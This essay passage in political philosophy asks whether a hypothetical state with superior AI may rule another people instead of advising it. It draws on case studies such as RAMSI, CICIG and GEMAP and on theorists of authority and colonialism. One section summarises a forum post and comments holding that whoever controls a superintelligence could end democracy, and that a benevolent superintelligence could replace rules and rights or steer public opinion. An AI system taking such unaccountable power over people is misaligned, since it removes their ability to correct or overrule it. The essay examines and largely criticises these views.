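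This makes the gamble on Aldmark much less attractive. If Aldmark keeps its promises with probability *p*, and Benorans score 10 when it breaks them, its rule now beats the alternative only when:

80*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 75

So *p* must exceed 13/14, or about 93 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when the alternative was self-government without help. But if an unfaithful Aldmark would cut off its AI after Benora came to depend on it, leaving Benorans at 40, the threshold falls to 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

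Aldmark could refuse to lend its systems unless it ruled. Benorans would then really have to choose between 50 and 80, and someone who cared only about results might advise them to accept Aldmark's rule. But Aldmark would be responsible for much of the gap. An outsider that withholds help it could easily give, to gain power, gives people a reason to doubt its disposition, unless it has another reason to refuse, such as fear that corrupt officials would misuse the systems.

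The last 5 points could come from several differences between advising and ruling. One is that a government can ignore advice. Sometimes it does so only because people want something else, as with the village schools. But if a health minister rejects a vaccine because he misunderstands the evidence, people are worse off by their own standards.

Self-government can also be slow. Parliament could avoid some delays by authorising an AI system in advance to shut a contaminated water main or release water from a dam, with a review afterwards. Parliament could cancel that authority at any time. Other delays are worth keeping because they give people time to object.

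Capture by local elites is harder to fix. A landowner might persuade the irrigation ministry to send water to his fields against the AI's advice. He might also be paying the officials who would have to stop this, so better advice would not help. Several governments with such problems have invited outsiders to do more than advise, and their experience gives some idea of how much power outsiders need.

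### Police and magistrates by invitation

*Governance Delegation Agreements* (Matanock 2014) studies treaties that let outsiders exercise legal authority in a country for a limited time. The outsiders either have the final say over a function such as policing (full delegation) or share decisions with local officials (partial delegation). Matanock argues that shared authority is enough for simple tasks, such as convicting particular criminals. Restoring the rule of law is more complex because police, prosecutors and courts have to work together, and she thinks outsiders with the final say can coordinate them better. If she is right, some of what outsiders achieve depends on their having power.

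Her main example of full delegation is the Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI), which Australia led. By 2003, militias had taken over much of the Solomon Islands police and were extorting money from the treasury. The prime minister, Allan Kemakeza, had relied on one militia for his own security until it demanded more than the government could pay and threatened his cabinet. He asked for help, and RAMSI brought more than 2,000 soldiers, police and other staff to a country of fewer than half a million people. RAMSI's police took no orders from the local force, and all RAMSI members had immunity from local law for what they did on duty. Foreigners also served as prosecutors and magistrates. But the agreement had to be reviewed every year, and the Solomon Islands parliament could end the agreement by majority vote.

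Hayward-Jones reports in *Australia's costly investment in Solomon Islands* that about 3,700 firearms were surrendered or confiscated within three months. Matanock reports that the homicide rate fell from 17.6 per 100,000 people in 2003 to 4.3 in 2004, though the two figures come from different sources. Child mortality, which had risen during the crisis, began to fall faster than it had in the 1990s.

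Australia offered Papua New Guinea a similar arrangement, but Papua New Guinea's government was stronger and some of its politicians resisted. The courts rejected immunity for the Australians, and in 2005 the two countries settled for a smaller programme in which Australian officials shared decisions with local ones. Neither the murder rate nor child mortality clearly fell.

Matanock takes the contrast as support for her theory, but it is only one comparison, and the countries differed in other ways besides the outsiders' authority. RAMSI had far more staff and money per resident, and Solomon Islands was recovering from a collapse that Papua New Guinea had not suffered.

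She also compared two groups of 15 countries or periods after a civil war. In the first group, a UN peacekeeping mission had come with the government's consent. The second group was similar but had no such mission. War returned in four cases in the first group and nine in the second. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant when three missions were classified differently, and there were too few cases to separate full from partial delegation.

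Even full delegation in Solomon Islands gave outsiders much less power than Aldmark wants. Solomon Islanders kept an elected government that had invited the mission and a parliament that could make it leave. RAMSI is therefore good evidence that a country in crisis may need to lend outsiders some authority, but not that the country should give up the power to take that authority back.

The mission was less successful at making itself unnecessary. It stayed until June 2017 and, according to The Strategist's *Saving Solomon Islands from crocodiles* (2017), cost close to A$3 billion. Hayward-Jones puts Australia's spending in the first ten years at A$2.6 billion, roughly A$5,000 per inhabitant, and criticises the mission for building parallel bureaucracies and having no plan for leaving. Devpolicy's *Looking to a future without RAMSI* (2014) objects that her report never estimated what the mission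 should have cost or carefully compared its cost with its objectives.

Jon Fraenkel, who worked on an independent review of RAMSI, agreed that it had left limited skills behind. According to the Solomon Times, he told reporters that RAMSI's own staff had met many of the ministries' performance targets and that there was little evidence of dramatic improvement in the local civil service.

### Investigating the people in power

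Guatemala invited outsiders to deal with elite capture. In 2007, UN-appointed investigators at its International Commission against Impunity (CICIG) began pursuing criminal networks that had survived within the state after the civil war. Guatemala's courts had rejected an earlier version that gave foreigners more independent power. Under the final agreement, CICIG could investigate, and could join Guatemalan prosecutors in court at their invitation. Its mandate ran for two years at a time, and the government could not cancel it in between.

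By early 2011, CICIG had helped to prosecute 11 cases, seven of which had ended in convictions. In 2008, only about 2 per cent of murder cases with charges had led to a conviction. Eleven cases are few, and most prosecutors had far fewer resources than CICIG, but CICIG deliberately took cases that were otherwise unlikely to succeed. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT 2015) reports that CICIG later charged a former president and vice-president, and that its work set off protests that helped to force President Otto Pérez Molina from office.

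CICIG's effect on violence is less certain. Matanock saw no clear break in the homicide rate up to 2011. International Crisis Group found in *Saving Guatemala's Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (2018) that murder rates fell by an average of 5 per cent a year after 2007, and it estimates that CICIG's work prevented about 4,500 homicides over ten years. Trejo and Nieto-Matiz (2019), in *Containing Large-Scale Criminal Violence through Internationalized Prosecution*, put the figure above 18,000. Both estimates compare Guatemala with a hypothetical Guatemala without the commission, and the fourfold difference shows how much the results depend on how researchers construct that hypothetical.

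President Jimmy Morales, whom CICIG had investigated over campaign money, announced in 2018 that he would end its mandate, and the commission closed the next year despite wide public support. IBI Consultants, a research firm, partly blames the commission for its closure, because many people thought its choice of cases had become political. The firm also found only fragmentary evidence of lasting improvement in the police and prosecution service.

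Successful outsiders may weaken support for local institutions. In a survey described in *Untouchable Forces* (2020), reminding Guatemalans of a successful foreign commission made them less likely to think that dealing with crime should be the state's job. Aldmark's AI could have the same effect in Benora if people credited it for every success and blamed their ministers for every failure.

### A second signature in Liberia

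Liberia gave outsiders a narrower power. Under the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP), which its transitional government signed in 2005, foreign experts at the central bank, the main port, the airport and other public bodies had to co-sign payments, so they could block a payment but not order one. Lyons (2005) explains in *GEMAP* that an earlier draft would also have brought in foreign judges, and that Liberia agreed to the final version after donors threatened to withhold aid. The co-signing powers were to last three years, with a possible extension.

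*Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010), which the US aid agency commissioned to review its part of the programme, reports that revenue rose by 37 per cent in the first year, after the finance ministry introduced bank payment slips. At the state companies, the foreign controllers refused to sign for purchases that broke the rules or were not in the budget. They also moved salaries from cash to bank accounts, which made it harder to pay workers who did not exist. One controller, however, left the country rather than face a conflict-of-interest charge.

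Liberians took over the co-signing in autumn 2009, and six months later reviewers saw no sign that controls had slipped. But Cohen and colleagues also complain that the programme had collected almost no data on its results. They think President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf's support was central to its success, though before taking office she had said her government would not need it. Ciorciari, in *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, concludes that the programme's reforms proved hard to sustain once domestic commitment weakened.

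Benora could use the same idea without foreign controllers. Its parliament could require an AI system to check every large payment and publish reasons for each refusal. Parliament would keep the right to override a refusal by open vote. A corrupt minister could not bribe or threaten the system as he could a human official, although he might be able to bribe the engineers who maintained it. This could recover some of the points that Benora loses to capture, and nobody in Aldmark would need the power to make Benora's budget.

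### Why leaders accept limits on themselves

The political scientist Stephen Krasner has long argued for arrangements in which states share authority with outsiders. In *Sharing Sovereignty* (2004), he calls the usual remedies for badly governed states inadequate, whether outsiders advise the government or temporarily replace it. In *Building Democracy After Conflict*, he argues that bad government lasts because leaders who have secure borders, foreign aid and raw materials to export have little reason to strike a better bargain with their own people. Sharing authority with outsiders may allow bargains that leave both leaders and people better off.

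Krasner thinks such an arrangement can last if it is a "self-enforcing equilibrium", in which both sides keep wanting to cooperate. Ciorciari, who conducted more than 150 interviews for case studies of shared authority, finds that this is uncommon. Most agreements are grudging compromises that weak governments make under pressure. Sharing authority over courts and police is especially difficult because outsiders need the cooperation of the officials whose power they are trying to limit.

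The three cases fit this account fairly well. Kemakeza needed protection from the militias, and Liberia needed money from donors. Morales had little to gain from a commission that was investigating him. Leaders seem to accept real limits mainly when they are desperate, and may withdraw their consent once they recover. In a talk at the American Academy in Berlin (2016), Krasner advised outsiders to aim for "good-enough" government, with security, basic services and some growth, because outsiders can achieve only what fits the incentives of local elites.

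### Experts that can be copied or switched off

When RAMSI's magistrates went home, they took their skills with them, and no colonial power could have left behind a copy of its civil service. Benora could, however, keep a copy of an AI model. Companies such as China's DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the numbers that determine how the model works and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot take back copies already downloaded.

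Benora would still need computers, electricity and engineers to run a copy, so having one would not make it independent. The best open-weight models are usually some months behind the leading closed ones, and a copy does not improve unless someone updates it. A copy also cannot arrest a militia leader. About 83 per cent of Australia's spending on RAMSI went on law and justice, and much of that work involved police and soldiers doing things that no adviser can do.

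The most capable systems usually run on the developer's computers, and the developer or its government can cut off access. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A hospital that had handed its emergency admissions to one of those models could have been in serious trouble during the few weeks without it.

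Dependence on a supplier gives it power even if it never asks to rule. Suppose Benorans score 75 with Aldmark's hosted AI and would fall back to 50 without it. Their government would be better off accepting any demand that lowered their score by less than 25 points than losing access. If it kept a local open-weight model that could maintain a score of 70, Aldmark could extract only concessions that lowered the score by less than 5 points. A weaker model that Benora controls is therefore worth paying for even if the government hardly ever uses it.

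Benora may not get to choose which kind of help it receives. Forethought notes that the first project to build AGI might share power by publishing its models or giving copies to political leaders, but that the project would decide whether to do so. Benora would be in a stronger position if several suppliers competed, or if it secured its copy before one of them was far ahead.

Advice can also turn into rule if ministers approve whatever the model recommends. Second opinions from a rival model and regular practice for officials in governing without the model would help prevent this, but they would take time and might lower the score from 75 to 73. That would strengthen the case for Aldmark's rule by 2 points, but keeping the ability to govern without the model is worth the small loss.

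### A government that misuses the help

All of this assumes that Benora's government wants its people to do well. Suppose instead that the government is predatory and its people score only 20. It might use Aldmark's AI to collect more tax and track down critics, lowering their score to 15. If Aldmark's rule would give Benorans 80, its advantage would be 65 points rather than 5. The main problem would no longer be the government's ignorance, so better advice could not solve it.

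Copying the system makes this worse. Aldmark could refuse to serve the secret police if it hosted the system, but it could not recall a model they had downloaded. A downloaded copy would protect a predatory Benoran government from Aldmark's pressure just as it would protect a decent one.

Aldmark could try to bypass the government by offering its AI directly to farmers, clinics and journalists. Even if this raised the score to 35, Aldmark's rule would still be 45 points better. The government could also block the service or punish people for using it, and it would be unlikely to invite in a commission like CICIG unless it was desperate. The argument for assistance largely fails here, and anyone who cares only about results has to take seriously the case for outside rule of a very unjust state.

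But Aldmark would probably have to take power by force, and the deaths and destruction would count against the 80 points it promises. Its advantage would also depend on nobody in Benora being able to govern decently with its help. If Aldmark removed the predators and Benorans then elected a government that used the AI well, they would score 75 without Aldmark in charge. The only reason for Aldmark to stay would again be the extra 5 points.

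## The case for accepting rule by a better outsider

Even five points on an invented scale could mean thousands fewer child deaths a year in a large country. Anyone who thinks governments exist to serve the people they govern will wonder what principle could justify losing those lives. Some philosophers conclude that peoples have no basic right to govern themselves.

### When a ruler's orders bind

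The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that authority is a service. An order binds someone if she would do better at what she already has reason to do by following it than by relying on her own judgement. A Benoran mother, for instance, has reason to give her child safe medicine. If Aldmark's regulators know far more than she does about which medicines are safe, their rules can bind her, even though the regulators are foreign and she never chose them.

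Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains that such an order replaces the reasons the ruler has already weighed, rather than adding one more to them. Suppose Aldmark is right about whether a medicine is safe 95 per cent of the time, and the mother 70 per cent. If she obeys only when she agrees, she is still following her own judgement and is right only 70 per cent of the time. She gains from Aldmark's knowledge only if she also obeys when she thinks Aldmark is wrong. In return, the ruler should act mainly on reasons that apply to the people it commands. A rule that made Benorans buy Aldmark's drugs for the sake of Aldmark's drug companies would not meet this requirement.

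Raz thought that a ruler's authority could vary by topic and by person, so an expert pharmacologist might owe Aldmark no obedience about medicines. His test compares obeying a ruler with acting on one's own judgement, not with obeying a different ruler. Benora's own government could pass it too, especially with Aldmark's AI to advise it. The test therefore supports obeying a good foreign regulator who is already in charge much more than it supports putting one in charge.

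Raz's second condition is that deciding well must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than have an expert choose a better one. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys has no reason to resist, but if the choice were an important exercise of her autonomy, the ban might not bind her, even if the board had chosen well.

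This condition protects self-government less than one might expect. Parliament already decides school policy for a Benoran voter, and her vote almost never changes the result, so Aldmark would take from her very little that she decides alone. A defender of self-government therefore has to show that deciding together has a value of its own for each participant. The condition also involves a comparison, so it may protect self-government less as the outside ruler improves. A patient might insist on choosing her own treatment when her doctor is only slightly better at choosing, but defer to the doctor when her life depends on the difference.

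Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, so a ruler's ability is not enough. Placani doubts that people often can know this. They may merely act as if the authority were legitimate, they may have no way to weigh getting better decisions against making their own, and what counts as a better decision may be too vague. Knowing would be harder still if the ruler were far more capable than its subjects, since they would struggle to check its work. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that Raz's account cannot explain why a democratic decision should bind people apart from how sound it is. Someone who cares only about results would reply that soundness is the only reason it should bind them.

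### Democracy as a means

Raz explains when people should obey a ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from the question of which form of government to have. On that second question, the philosopher Richard Arneson is the most thorough instrumentalist. He supports democracy for most modern countries, but in *Debate* he holds that when a democracy is legitimate, it is because "its operation over time produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative".

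*Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson 2009) begins with the line "things belong to people who are good for them", from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*. In the play's prologue, a valley goes to fruit growers who plan to irrigate it, rather than to the herders who used to live there. The example suits Aldmark's case well, except that Brecht's herders hear the plan and give up the valley themselves.

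Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, points out that an undemocratic government for Canada would not have to be good. It would only have to do slightly better than every feasible alternative. Much then depends on what "feasible" means. An option could count as feasible if it would work once enough people accepted it, or only if it would work given what people believe now. If most Benorans would strike and riot against Aldmark, the 80 points it promises may be feasible only in the first sense.

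For an instrumentalist like Arneson, the results of good government can include people living as equals, as well as health and income. He argues that even this result can favour a ruler nobody elected. He imagines a leader with unrivalled power who uses it to keep everyone else on equal terms, and compares this with a society like mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, where a permanent Protestant majority could use fair votes to keep Catholics down. Catholics might well live more like equals under the leader, though nobody would be the leader's equal. If Benora had a despised minority, Aldmark could make the same case to that minority.

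The same method can also support a strong defence of democracy. Christiano (2011), in *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy*, relies on studies which find that democracies normally protect certain urgent human rights and that other regimes, including partial democracies, reliably fail to. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that market economies under democratic government will remain the best approach even after AI has transformed the economy. These are serious reasons to expect Aldmark to disappoint. But no government in Christiano's evidence had Aldmark's abilities, and if a government with those abilities protected these rights as well as democracies do, the evidence would no longer count against it.

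### Whether a takeover is wrong in itself

Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, argues that colonialism was wrong because of the massacres, slavery, famine, theft and lasting inequality that came with it, and that it would not be wrong without them. By colonialism he means one political group taking control of another, in a different territory, without its consent. He thinks no actual colonial project comes close to being defensible. Most people, by contrast, think colonialism was wrong whatever its results. The philosopher Margaret Moore, whom Weltman quotes, says that many treat its injustice, like that of slavery, as one of "the fixed points of our moral compass".

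Weltman gives three examples of takeovers that reverse the usual roles, and he would not object in principle to any of them. In the first, Afghans facing starvation seize part of Colorado to grow food, then govern it democratically and respect everyone's rights. In the second, people from a former British colony lose their land to climate change and peacefully occupy the Isle of Wight after Britain refuses to admit them. In the third, Canada annexes the United States without bloodshed and brings universal health care.

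The philosopher Lea Ypi holds that colonialism is always wrong because it denies people equal and reciprocal terms of association. Weltman replies that the terms could be equal. The United States, for example, could have made Hawaii a state and its people citizens on the day it took the islands. The only remaining objection would be that one side imposed the arrangement, but nearly every state imposes itself on people who never agreed to it. Ypi compares a better colonial ruler to parents who end their child's bad forced marriage and then force the child into a good one. Weltman thinks this comparison shows that her argument really rests on a people's right to decide its own political status.

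Weltman thinks a people's right to govern itself would justify too much if it were strong enough to rule out every takeover. It would also let states close their borders to almost anyone, let rich regions secede to avoid taxes, and let Quebec leave Canada even though the First Nations who live there tend to oppose it. He admits that he has not shown this for every version of the right, and the gap is important. A person's right to refuse a marriage is nearly absolute, but it gives her no right to refuse to pay tax. A people's right to govern itself might likewise forbid conquest while leaving that people with duties to migrants and the poor.

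Weltman also finds his view in the Indian independence movement. When the Indian National Congress demanded complete self-rule in 1930, it justified the demand mostly by listing the damage that British rule had done. But the Congress began its declaration by claiming freedom as an inalienable right, and in the sentence Weltman quotes, the charge that Britain had "deprived the Indian people of their freedom" comes before the mention of exploitation. The Congress seems to have objected both to the damage and to the loss of freedom itself.

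In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, Valentini tests Ypi's view with a hypothetical case. Sweden peacefully takes over Canada without asking, governs it justly and gives Canadians the same political rights as everyone else. If this wrongs individual Canadians because they did not consent, then police officers wrong a violent attacker when they stop him without his consent, and Sweden wrongs the few anarchists at home who reject the state. If instead it wrongs Canada as a group, then groups must matter apart from the people in them, and a tyrannical state would have a complaint against a takeover that its own subjects wanted.

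Valentini concludes that a takeover that makes a society more just cannot be wrong in itself. She leaves open whether a takeover that makes it no more just, such as a hypothetical Swedish takeover of Canada, might be. It might disrespect Canadians by ignoring their accepted way of making decisions, as jumping a queue shows disrespect in Britain. But people have a claim to such respect only if their institutions are already reasonably just, and she doubts that many colonised societies, or their colonisers, met that standard.

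These arguments help Aldmark less than they seem to, because the Canadians in Valentini's example and the Coloradans in Weltman's can vote under their new rulers, and Benorans could not. Valentini thinks it is wrong for any government, foreign or domestic, to deny people equal standing in making the law. On her view, Aldmark could more easily justify annexing Benora and giving every Benoran a vote than governing it as a dependency. Only Arneson's position would allow Aldmark to deny Benorans the vote, and only if the results were good enough.

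### The benevolent overlord

Writers on AI have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a 2026 forum post, argues that whoever controlled an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat any opposition, so democracy would survive only if they allowed it. The author fears the end of democracy because its likely replacement is totalitarian rule, but also writes that people want good government rather than democracy as such, and worries that making democracy permanent would shut out something better. In the comments, the author calls the vote less important than property rights and individual liberties.

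One commenter goes much further, arguing that a benevolent superintelligence would make fixed rules unnecessary. People bind governments with fixed rules because they cannot trust governments and want to know in advance what the law will allow, but these rules sometimes give results that nobody wants. The superintelligence could make the right exception each time and tell anyone who asked whether a plan would get them into trouble. The commenter thinks many rights would become unnecessary too. On this account, Americans protect hate speech mainly because they do not trust officials to decide which speech to ban, and the superintelligence could make that decision. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture announcement, similarly argues that rules help people who forget things, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate, so agents without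 these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law.

Another commenter argues that voting would mean little anyway, since a superintelligence could steer public opinion towards any result. Someone else replies that there might be many such systems instead of one.

If the overlord really is benevolent and wise, the commenter's argument is hard to fault on mistrust but weaker on disagreement. Benorans who disagree about which speech is hateful would still disagree if they all trusted the judge, and even a benevolent judge would have to side with some of them. The post warns that nobody could repair a design mistake in an AI built to protect democracy against all later orders. Nobody could repair the mistakes of an overlord that can't be overruled, either.

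### Whether the rule against takeovers has exceptions

Sweden's takeover still seems wrong to many people. Valentini's explanation is that real takeovers are usually violent and predatory, so a blanket rule against them is the best policy, and people who have absorbed the rule apply it even to a harmless imaginary case. This would explain why people have the intuition if it is mistaken, but it does not show that the intuition is mistaken. It also raises an awkward question for the instrumentalist, since a rule justified by the usual results of takeovers seems to lose its justification when the results are unusual.

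It keeps its point for anyone who cannot reliably recognise the unusual case. Suppose that only one proposed takeover in fifty would turn out as promised. Suppose too that Aldmark's leaders approve 90 per cent of the good proposals, but also mistake 10 per cent of the bad ones for good. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would approve 18 of the 20 good ones and 98 of the 980 bad ones:

18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16 per cent

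So even after careful scrutiny, about five in six of the takeovers the leaders approved would go wrong. On the earlier figures, Aldmark's offer needed a 57 per cent chance of success to beat unaided self-government, and 93 per cent to beat self-government with Aldmark's AI. The leaders could approve only about one in 70 bad proposals to reach the first threshold, and about one in 700 to reach the second.

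Raz's test can therefore be used against Aldmark. If its leaders would do better by obeying a rule against takeovers than by trusting their own judgement, the rule binds them even when they feel sure, as past empires did, that they are the exception. Aldmark can fairly object that the record covers only governments without AI, so its own odds may be much better than one in fifty. AI might also cut its error rate. But its leaders most need to predict their own conduct once nobody can remove them, and they have strong motives to be optimistic about that.

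A rule against conquest is harder to defend when a takeover would certainly succeed. The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to keep a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good. Even a successful takeover could do harm by encouraging other conquests. If Aldmark's success gained Benora 30 points but led to a failed imitation in which a similar country lost 40, the world would be worse off. But an outsider strong enough to disarm every other state could prevent imitations. A consistent instrumentalist would then have to set the rule aside and accept Aldmark's takeover.

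### How bad a government has to be

Short of that case, an instrumentalist needs to say how badly a people must fare before outsiders may replace its government. An instrumentalist could allow any takeover that brings a net gain, or set a minimum standard and protect every government that meets it.

In Buchanan's theory, a state must acceptably protect basic human rights to be legitimate, but it need not be democratic if democracy is infeasible or would endanger other rights. Stilz reports that these basic rights include life, subsistence, due process, free expression and freedom from slavery and persecution. A people can claim self-determination only against a government that persists in grave injustice. If Aldmark already ruled Benora and respected these rights, Benorans would have no claim to independence, unless Buchanan's rule against displacing legitimate states supplied one. That rule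 would protect Benora only if its own government had acceptably protected basic rights, and only if a bloodless takeover counted as a serious injustice. The rule offers little to many precolonial societies, because they did not have states of the kind Buchanan describes and he suggests disregarding displacements before 1945. Stilz objects that people want to make their institutions as well as benefit from them.

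The difference between the two answers grows as the outsider improves. Suppose that a takeover costs 10 points, and that the floor is 30.

| Government | Score | Net gain, outsider at 80 | Net gain, outsider at 95 | Below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predatory government | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benora's governments, unaided | 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benora with Aldmark's AI | 75 | No | Yes | No |
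| Very well-run democracy | 84 | No | Yes | No |

If any net gain is enough, the threshold rises point for point with the outsider's ability, from 70 to 85. The best-run democracy in the world would then be open to a takeover, and so would Aldmark as soon as someone else did better still. Each change of ruler would subtract 10 points, and governments that expected to be replaced would have little reason to plan ahead. An instrumentalist must count these effects as results too, and so has good grounds for preferring a floor. But with a floor, a people could stay at 50 when 95 was possible, and some of them would die because they were governed less well.

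It is also unclear how just a society must be to have protection, because Valentini lets readers supply their own standard of reasonable justice. If a society had to satisfy the whole of Rawls's theory of justice, hardly any existing state would be protected, but more would be if respect for basic liberties and equal opportunity were enough.

A floor can also rise over time, because what counts as a credible effort depends on the means available. Nobody blames a government of 1900 for lacking antibiotics, but a government that kept them out of its clinics today would be failing its people. If Aldmark offered Benora a free system for diagnosing sick children, and ministers refused it to protect a friend's laboratory, they might fall below a floor they used to meet. The floor depends on what Benora's government could do with help, so it would not rise merely because Aldmark could do better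 by ruling Benora itself.

Once a government has fallen below the floor, outsiders may have grounds to remove it, but they need a further argument to stay. Stilz accepts that, after a necessary and proportionate intervention, outsiders may sometimes rule until the people can form a decent government. Weltman replies that this concedes his main point, and that on Stilz's theory every government is temporary, since any of them can lose its legitimacy. The comparison is strained because Stilz would require Aldmark to work towards leaving from the day it arrived, and an ordinary government has no such duty.

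## Reasons for self-government that do not depend on results

Suppose that Aldmark's promises are all true. It would govern Benora better than Benorans could, even if they had its AI to help them. It would always use its ability for their benefit, and they know that both of these things will remain true. Some people would still think that Aldmark should not rule. They need an argument that holds under these assumptions, and they have to say how much health and prosperity Benorans should give up for self-government. Mill's warning about passive citizens is not such an argument, because losing public spirit is itself a bad result.

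### People as makers of their institutions

Stilz thinks people have an interest in their institutions both as "takers", who benefit from courts and clinics, and as "makers", who want to create and maintain those institutions together. Aldmark could serve Benorans perfectly as takers while giving them no part in creating or maintaining their institutions.

People make a state through ordinary acts like paying taxes, obeying the law, voting and cooperating with officials. In a well-run country, most do so willingly because they know others are doing their part. Stilz compares this with her attachment to her university. She skips college-wide meetings and cannot name all the deans, but she would be upset if the university merged with another, even if her terms of employment stayed the same. She would also feel disrespected if a dean overruled her colleagues' choice of a new professor, even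 if the dean imposed the candidate she preferred.

On her theory, a state has a claim to rule people if it protects their basic rights and most of them, while free to think and speak, affirm that they are part of it. A tourist in Brazil needs some system of law but has no reason to care whose it is. If Argentina annexed Brazil, the tourist could obey Argentine law just as well. But a Brazilian who values what he and his fellow citizens have built would lose something, even if Argentine law were equally good.

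This objection to Aldmark holds under all three assumptions, but it depends on how Benorans feel. Albert Einstein reportedly said that he regarded allegiance to a government as a business matter, like dealing with a life insurance company. Stilz accepts that a nation of people who felt this way would have a much weaker objection to a just foreign ruler. She expects most citizens to protest strongly against even a benevolent annexation. This is plausible, but she offers no survey evidence for it.

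A people might also come to affirm foreign rule. American planters overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893 and the United States annexed the islands five years later, but in the 1950s Hawaii's voters overwhelmingly chose statehood. Stilz concludes that any reason to restore independence no longer held. The vote is weaker evidence of affirmation than it looks, because Native Hawaiians were by then a minority and the ballot did not offer independence. Still, if Benorans freely came to affirm Aldmark's rule, Stilz would have little objection. She requires that they can form and express dissenting views, but not that they can vote.

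She also limits how much her argument can justify. Basic rights come first, so a people may not secure its own government if doing so would lead to persecution or starvation. A group has its strongest claim to new boundaries when its rulers abuse it, deny it the vote and leave it alienated. If its members are alienated but justly treated and able to vote, their claim is weaker. It can justify at least "moderate costs" to others, but perhaps not very heavy ones. Benorans under Aldmark would be justly treated but unable to vote, so their claim falls somewhere in between. A history of oppression would strengthen it, just as a wife may reasonably leave a husband who used to drink, even if he is now sober and loving. Aldmark has no such history in Benora, but taking power by force would create one.

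Moore (2016), in *Justice and Colonialism*, agrees that colonised people wanted a government they could see as theirs, but thinks Stilz is wrong to treat this as a matter of individual freedom. On Moore's account, people want their rulers to share their group identity. That would explain why many Irish people felt they were under alien rule even though they elected members to the British Parliament. It would also make Benorans' complaint harder to resolve, since an AI administration steeped in Benoran customs would still belong to Aldmark.

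Moore adds that alien rule is disrespectful because it suggests that a group is unfit to govern itself. Aldmark could reply that it is only stating a fact about who governs better. But someone can be fit for a task without being the best person available to do it. Buchanan is Stilz's main example of an instrumentalist, but he and Ritwik Agrawal have since argued that colonialism's fundamental wrong was to deny people autonomy, according to *What’s (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*.

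AI creates a further difficulty for Stilz. The citizens she describes make their state, because it could not function without their willing contributions. If machines raised the revenue, kept order and staffed the offices, people could still be attached to their state, but their everyday cooperation would no longer sustain it. They would make it mainly by deciding what the machines should do. This is as true of Benora's own government as of Aldmark's, so Benora would keep this reason for self-government only if its citizens made real decisions.

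### Decisions that are a people's own

Valentini's challenge was that a takeover must wrong either individuals, most of whom never consented to their own government either, or a group that somehow matters apart from its members. Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, answers with an example. He and his wife decide together how to raise their children. If they disagree and an outsider forces them to do what Renzo prefers, he gets the upbringing he wanted but loses something he cared about, because he and his wife no longer made the decision together. The outsider wrongs the family by wronging each of them, so this explanation does not assume that a family matters apart from its members. Citizens who are committed to making decisions together have a similar interest in doing so.

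Renzo thinks a community can determine its own future only if it can act as a group and its decisions come from its members. He illustrates these conditions with a person in a coma, who cannot act, and a person under hypnosis, who acts on someone else's decisions. Annexation is like the coma because Benora would no longer exist as a group that could make decisions, and its people would vote, if at all, as citizens of Aldmark. Rule as a dependency is like hypnosis because Benora would still have its own laws, but Aldmark would write them.

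Threats are different because they leave the decision to the person threatened. An employee who opens a safe because a robber threatens her children still decides to open it, though under terrible pressure. If Aldmark used sanctions to pressure Benora into a trade agreement, it might do serious wrong, but Benorans would still decide how to respond.

Ability, disposition and assurance do not answer this argument, since none of them makes Aldmark's decisions the Benorans' own. The argument also counts against milder kinds of outside rule. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities under traditional leaders, saying he wanted a form of government that people understood and could take part in. Renzo holds that this would have wronged the people of Tanganyika even if it had worked as Cameron hoped, because the British would still have had a significant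 share in the decisions. The same would be true if Benorans ran their own districts but Aldmark could overrule their worst mistakes.

A dictator's subjects do not make their own laws either, so it is unclear what Aldmark would take from Benorans by replacing their dictator. Renzo replies that a second hypnotist who takes over from the first also violates the victim's right to decide for herself. This is convincing, but it does not show that the second hypnotist is worse than the first, and he may be much kinder.

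Renzo also argues that dictatorship and foreign rule are different wrongs. Under a dictator, some members of the community have far too much influence over its decisions, but the decisions are still the community's. A foreign ruler takes over the process from outside. This distinction may matter for what other countries are allowed to do, but it is much less clear that it matters to a farmer whom the secret police have silenced, since he has no more part in the dictator's decrees than he would have in Aldmark's. Renzo grants that the victims may not care about the difference. His argument is therefore strongest where Benorans already govern themselves together, or would if nobody stopped them.

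On Renzo's account, outsiders have to respect a group's decisions only if the group is reasonably just, and citizens who are not committed to deciding together do not suffer this particular wrong. Renzo does not say how much worse off people may be for the sake of making their own decisions, but his family example suggests an answer. Most people would let a court overrule parents who refuse their child a life-saving blood transfusion, but not parents who choose the second-best school.

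Benorans could also vote to accept Aldmark's rule. A smoker who asks a hypnotist for help is still in charge of her life as long as she can end the sessions. If she cannot, she made the first decision but does not control what follows. Benorans born after the vote would not have made even the first decision to accept Aldmark's rule.

### Being right and being in charge

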